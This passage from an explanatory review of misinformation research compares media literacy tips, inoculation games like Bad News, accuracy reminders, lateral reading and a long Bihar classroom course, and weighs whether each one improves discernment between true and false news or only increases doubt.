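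In the United States, the fake news tips lowered ratings of false claims by 0.14 points and had no significant effect on ratings of true ones. The bias tips lowered ratings of true claims by about 0.10 points, a borderline significant result, and had no clear effect on ratings of false ones. In Poland, the bias tips lowered ratings of true claims by 0.16 points. Neither set of tips improved discernment in either country, and no intervention had a significant effect in Hong Kong. Each group had only about 300 people, so the experiment could have missed small gains.

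In other trials, media literacy tips also increased doubt about true news. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2024) gave some of 1,200 Americans tips about health news. Those who received the tips became more sceptical of both inaccurate and accurate cancer news. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* found that tips about AI-generated images improved discernment but lowered average belief in real headlines from 4.90 to 4.40. General tips lowered it to 4.42.

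Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol (2026) report a more favorable result in *Brief and Effective*. In a representative sample of adults in Slovakia, tips significantly improved discernment of news about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. Where and how people receive tips also seems to matter. Amar and colleagues note that an earlier list of tips raised discernment by 0.11 standard deviations among urban Indians who used the internet, but had no effect when instructors taught it face to face.

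### Games that show how manipulation works

Other researchers have people practice manipulation themselves. They call this inoculation because it exposes people to a weak dose of misinformation in advance, as a vaccine does with a virus. In the best-known game, Bad News, the player spends about 15 minutes running a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. The player earns badges for impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19, covers three techniques.

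The developers of the game Bad News first reported clear benefits. In *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), 196 people judged 18 false headlines before and after playing either Bad News or an unrelated game. Those who played Bad News became better at spotting manipulation techniques and more confident in their judgments.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five earlier studies of the two games with signal detection methods. Basol and colleagues had also collected ratings of true headlines but had not reported them. The table shows discrimination using the measure Higham prefers, which depends only on the order of the ratings and equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Response bias runs from −1 (believing everything) to +1 (doubting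 everything).

| Group | People | Discrimination before and after | Response bias before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, online players (2019) | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, players (2020) | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Unrelated game (2020) | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, players (2021) | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Comparison group (2021) | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

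In the 2020 experiment, the players' ability to tell real news from fake hardly changed, and the difference could be due to chance, but they became clearly more inclined to doubt. Go Viral! players improved significantly, but the comparison group improved almost as much.

The large online study also shows a gain, but it used only two true headlines, both about widely reported events, and the researchers made up the false ones. Players already rated the true headlines close to the top of the scale before the game, so Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, argue that the study can't show how the game affects people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

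The main exception was an Indian study of 1,002 people, whose discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations after they played Bad News. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indians and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discrimination didn't improve (d = 0.04), and response bias didn't change significantly. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.30, so the original gain probably came at least partly from the difference in headlines.

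The games' supporters have replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell true from false without making them more sceptical overall. However, the pooled analysis that found a benefit from payment, which covered 30 experiments, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no better at telling true from false.

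In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford says the larger analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. But he points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as unrealistically obvious false items, pooling them won't remove it.

Some of the disagreement may come from what the tests measure. In the first Bad News study, the researchers wrote false items that used techniques from the game, and in the Go Viral! study, participants rated how manipulative items were. A player who has just learned to recognize conspiracy theories should do better on such items. That skill helps with real news only if false stories use these techniques more often than true ones do. A false report that a bridge has closed may use none of them, and a true report of a massacre may be full of emotional language.

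Inoculation doesn't always increase general doubt. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one version helped people recognize false statements that argued for delaying climate action, without changing how they judged three other kinds of statement. But the effect was only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Feedback may limit the added doubt. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment with 2,558 people in which response bias rose by 0.16 standard deviations among those who played Bad News and completed feedback exercises, compared with 0.35 among those who only played. The feedback group's discrimination improved by only 0.06. Feedback alone has not reliably substituted for the game. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, 282 people practiced sorting headlines with feedback, played Bad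 News or had no training, and the groups' discrimination did not differ significantly.

### Reminders about accuracy

An accuracy reminder teaches no new skill, because it is based on the assumption that people can already judge accuracy but are not paying attention to it. For example, a website might ask a visitor to rate the accuracy of one headline, in the hope that the visitor will keep accuracy in mind while reading and sharing others.

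In the pooled analysis of 30 experiments, reminders to think about accuracy changed neither discrimination nor response bias. This is weak evidence about ordinary scrolling, because asking everyone to judge headlines also prompts the comparison group to think about accuracy. The reminders might still help people who would otherwise share a post without considering whether it is true.

Copenhagen Business School's *We are poor at spotting fake news* describes a study in which some participants first looked for the opposites of words such as "true" and "genuine". They then judged about four percentage points more stories correctly and made better use of the information they received.

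### Leaving the page to check its source

Professional fact-checkers quickly leave a doubtful page and open others to find out who is behind it, what the evidence is and what independent sources report. This is called lateral reading. A student using it on an alarming article from an unfamiliar health institute would search for the institute's name and might learn that it sells the cure the article recommends.

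*Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* reports a test of such training in a Swedish school. Some classes spent about half an hour on a fact-checking workshop or on Bad News and then discussed it with their teacher, while others did neither. Three months later, neither trained group was significantly better than the untrained classes at judging credible and misleading news. Students who had taken the workshop didn't report using online checking tools more often.

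Earlier studies found gains of about 0.65 standard deviations shortly after the workshop, so the benefit may have faded. The Swedish study may also have missed a modest lasting gain. The researchers had planned for 1,000 students, enough to detect an effect of about 0.33, but only 459 completed both tests. The researchers also could not fully control how the school assigned classes.

Lateral reading differs from simply searching for a story, which can backfire when a false headline's wording leads to unreliable sites, as Aslett and colleagues found. The Swedish researchers warn that lateral reading carries a similar risk for students who know little about the subject, because they may find "evidence" on low-quality sites and can't recognize it as poor. Looking up the source, or the event in neutral words, is therefore safer than pasting the headline into a search engine.

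### Whether the gain lasts and carries over

Most studies give little information about lasting effects. In the meta-analysis of 42 inoculation studies, 35 measured results immediately after the lesson. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again a week later, both the lower belief in false claims and the added doubt about true ones had disappeared. In the pooled analysis of 30 experiments, however, discrimination had improved three to four weeks after the lessons, though people had also become stricter.

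*Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* tested an intervention with about 550 people in a country it describes as an informational autocracy, where a government holds power largely by controlling information. After four weeks, participants rated false political news as less accurate than a comparison group did (d = 0.27), while the two groups rated true news the same. Most of the improvement was on pro-government news. A Bayesian test supported the lower belief in false news but not the overall gain in discernment between true and false news.

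The best evidence for lasting effects comes from a much longer course, which Amar and colleagues ran with a government agency in Bihar. Their trial included 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. Over 14 weeks, some villages held four 90-minute classes on judging information, with a focus on health. Other villages held English classes instead, so both groups got a similar amount of attention.

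Afterwards, students rated four true and four false health stories, including six that the classes had not discussed. Discernment was 0.32 standard deviations higher in the villages where the course was taught. Belief fell for all four false stories, by between 0.18 standard deviations (phone towers cause cancer) and 0.44 (cow urine cures COVID-19). Four months later, the researchers tested 2,059 of the students again. The gain in discernment was still 0.26, and it was 0.31 on political stories, which the course had not covered. The students' parents had also got better at telling true from false.

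The gain in discernment does not prove that discrimination improved, because these students already believed nearly all the true stories. Suppose students believe 95 percent of true stories and 60 percent of false ones, and a course simply makes them 0.3 standard deviations more suspicious of both. They will then believe 91 percent of true stories and 48 percent of false ones. The gap widens from 35 to 43 points, though d' hasn't changed.

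Amar and colleagues found slightly more doubt about true stories just after the course. Four months later, that doubt was no longer detectable, but belief in false stories was still lower. This suggests that students learned something more specific than suspicion, although a signal detection analysis would be a better test. Different teachers taught the two subjects, so teaching quality may also explain part of the difference.

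The evidence that the course changed what students read or did is weaker. They reported checking facts more often, but the course had no overall effect on two choices with real consequences: whether to take a newspaper subscription or an entertainment magazine, and whether to volunteer to correct rumors in their community. Boys who took the course were more willing to act against misinformation, but girls were not. Only about one in ten participants owned a mobile phone, so the trial can't show how such a course would affect teenagers who scroll through news every day.

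The length of the course probably matters. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan tested one hour of in-person training on 1,224 Indians during the 2019 elections and found no significant effect. The Bihar course took six hours of class time, spread over months, with homework between sessions. But it also differed in its students, its content and its government backing, so the comparison can't show which difference was decisive. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers plan a trial in Brazilian public schools to compare two ways of teaching the subject. The magazine also reports a worry that politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want schools to teach students to recognize it.

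### Explanations without a verdict

A website can give readers facts about a particular story instead of teaching them a general skill. In the Copenhagen study, about 1,300 people judged whether short news stories were true or false and were right about 60 percent of the time. Some of them then saw a professional fact-checker's explanation with the verdict removed, so they had to reach their own conclusion. Their accuracy rose to 66 percent, with 15 percent fewer errors.

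Other participants saw the top headlines from a basic Google search. The headlines changed some people's minds, but in both directions, and overall accuracy didn't improve. The benefit therefore depends on the quality of the extra information. The fact-checker's explanation helped equally whether a story agreed or conflicted with people's politics. Daniel Hardt, one of the researchers, suggests that people may accept a conclusion more readily when they reach it themselves.

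This approach doesn't depend on people remembering a lesson, but someone has to investigate each story first, so it can't help in the first hours of a false report. Hardt hopes AI can provide such explanations for far more stories, though they would have to be accurate to help.

### Whether to teach doubt or trust

Most media literacy lessons teach people to find falsehoods. Where false news is rare, teaching people to recognize reliable news may prevent more mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 headlines are false, a lesson that ended all belief in the false ones would correct about 16 of the typical reader's mistakes. A lesson that raised belief in true headlines by two percentage points would correct 19. The real share may be much lower. *The news we use* cites an estimate that fake news makes up less than 1 percent of the news people consume.

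Rejecting true information can do more harm than believing false information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue, for example, that rejecting good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines does more harm than believing that 5G towers cause the disease.

Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024), in *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment*, tested media literacy tips on 3,919 Americans. One group read tips that encouraged scepticism, another read tips that encouraged trust in reliable news, and a third read a mixture. All three sets had similar effects on how people judged true and false news. The mixture worked best when three quarters of the headlines were true, which Altay and colleagues consider the most realistic share they tested. The trust tips also raised trust in traditional media.

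The mix of real and fake examples in a lesson may also affect students' trust in the media. *The news we use* describes an experiment in which people who saw a higher share of fake headlines came to trust the media less. They were no better at telling real headlines from fake ones, but they became more overconfident about their ability to do so. A class that practices mainly on fakes could therefore leave students with less trust in the media and more confidence in their own judgment than they should have.

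Where people get their news may matter as well. Gehle and colleagues surveyed 19,037 people in 19 countries about claims concerning the war in Ukraine. Those who relied more on newspapers were better at telling true claims from false ones, while those who got more of their news through messaging services did worse. Use of television news was not linked to performance. The survey can't show whether newspapers improve judgment or people with good judgment prefer newspapers.

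Teaching students to trust the news in general would do harm where the main outlets often mislead people. Amar and colleagues regard slightly more doubt as acceptable in India, because their students tended to believe nearly everything, true or false. They note that during the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, prominent Indian outlets broadcast video game footage as real combat. Someone who had learned to trust prominent outlets would have believed it. Students in such places need to learn which particular sources have a good record.
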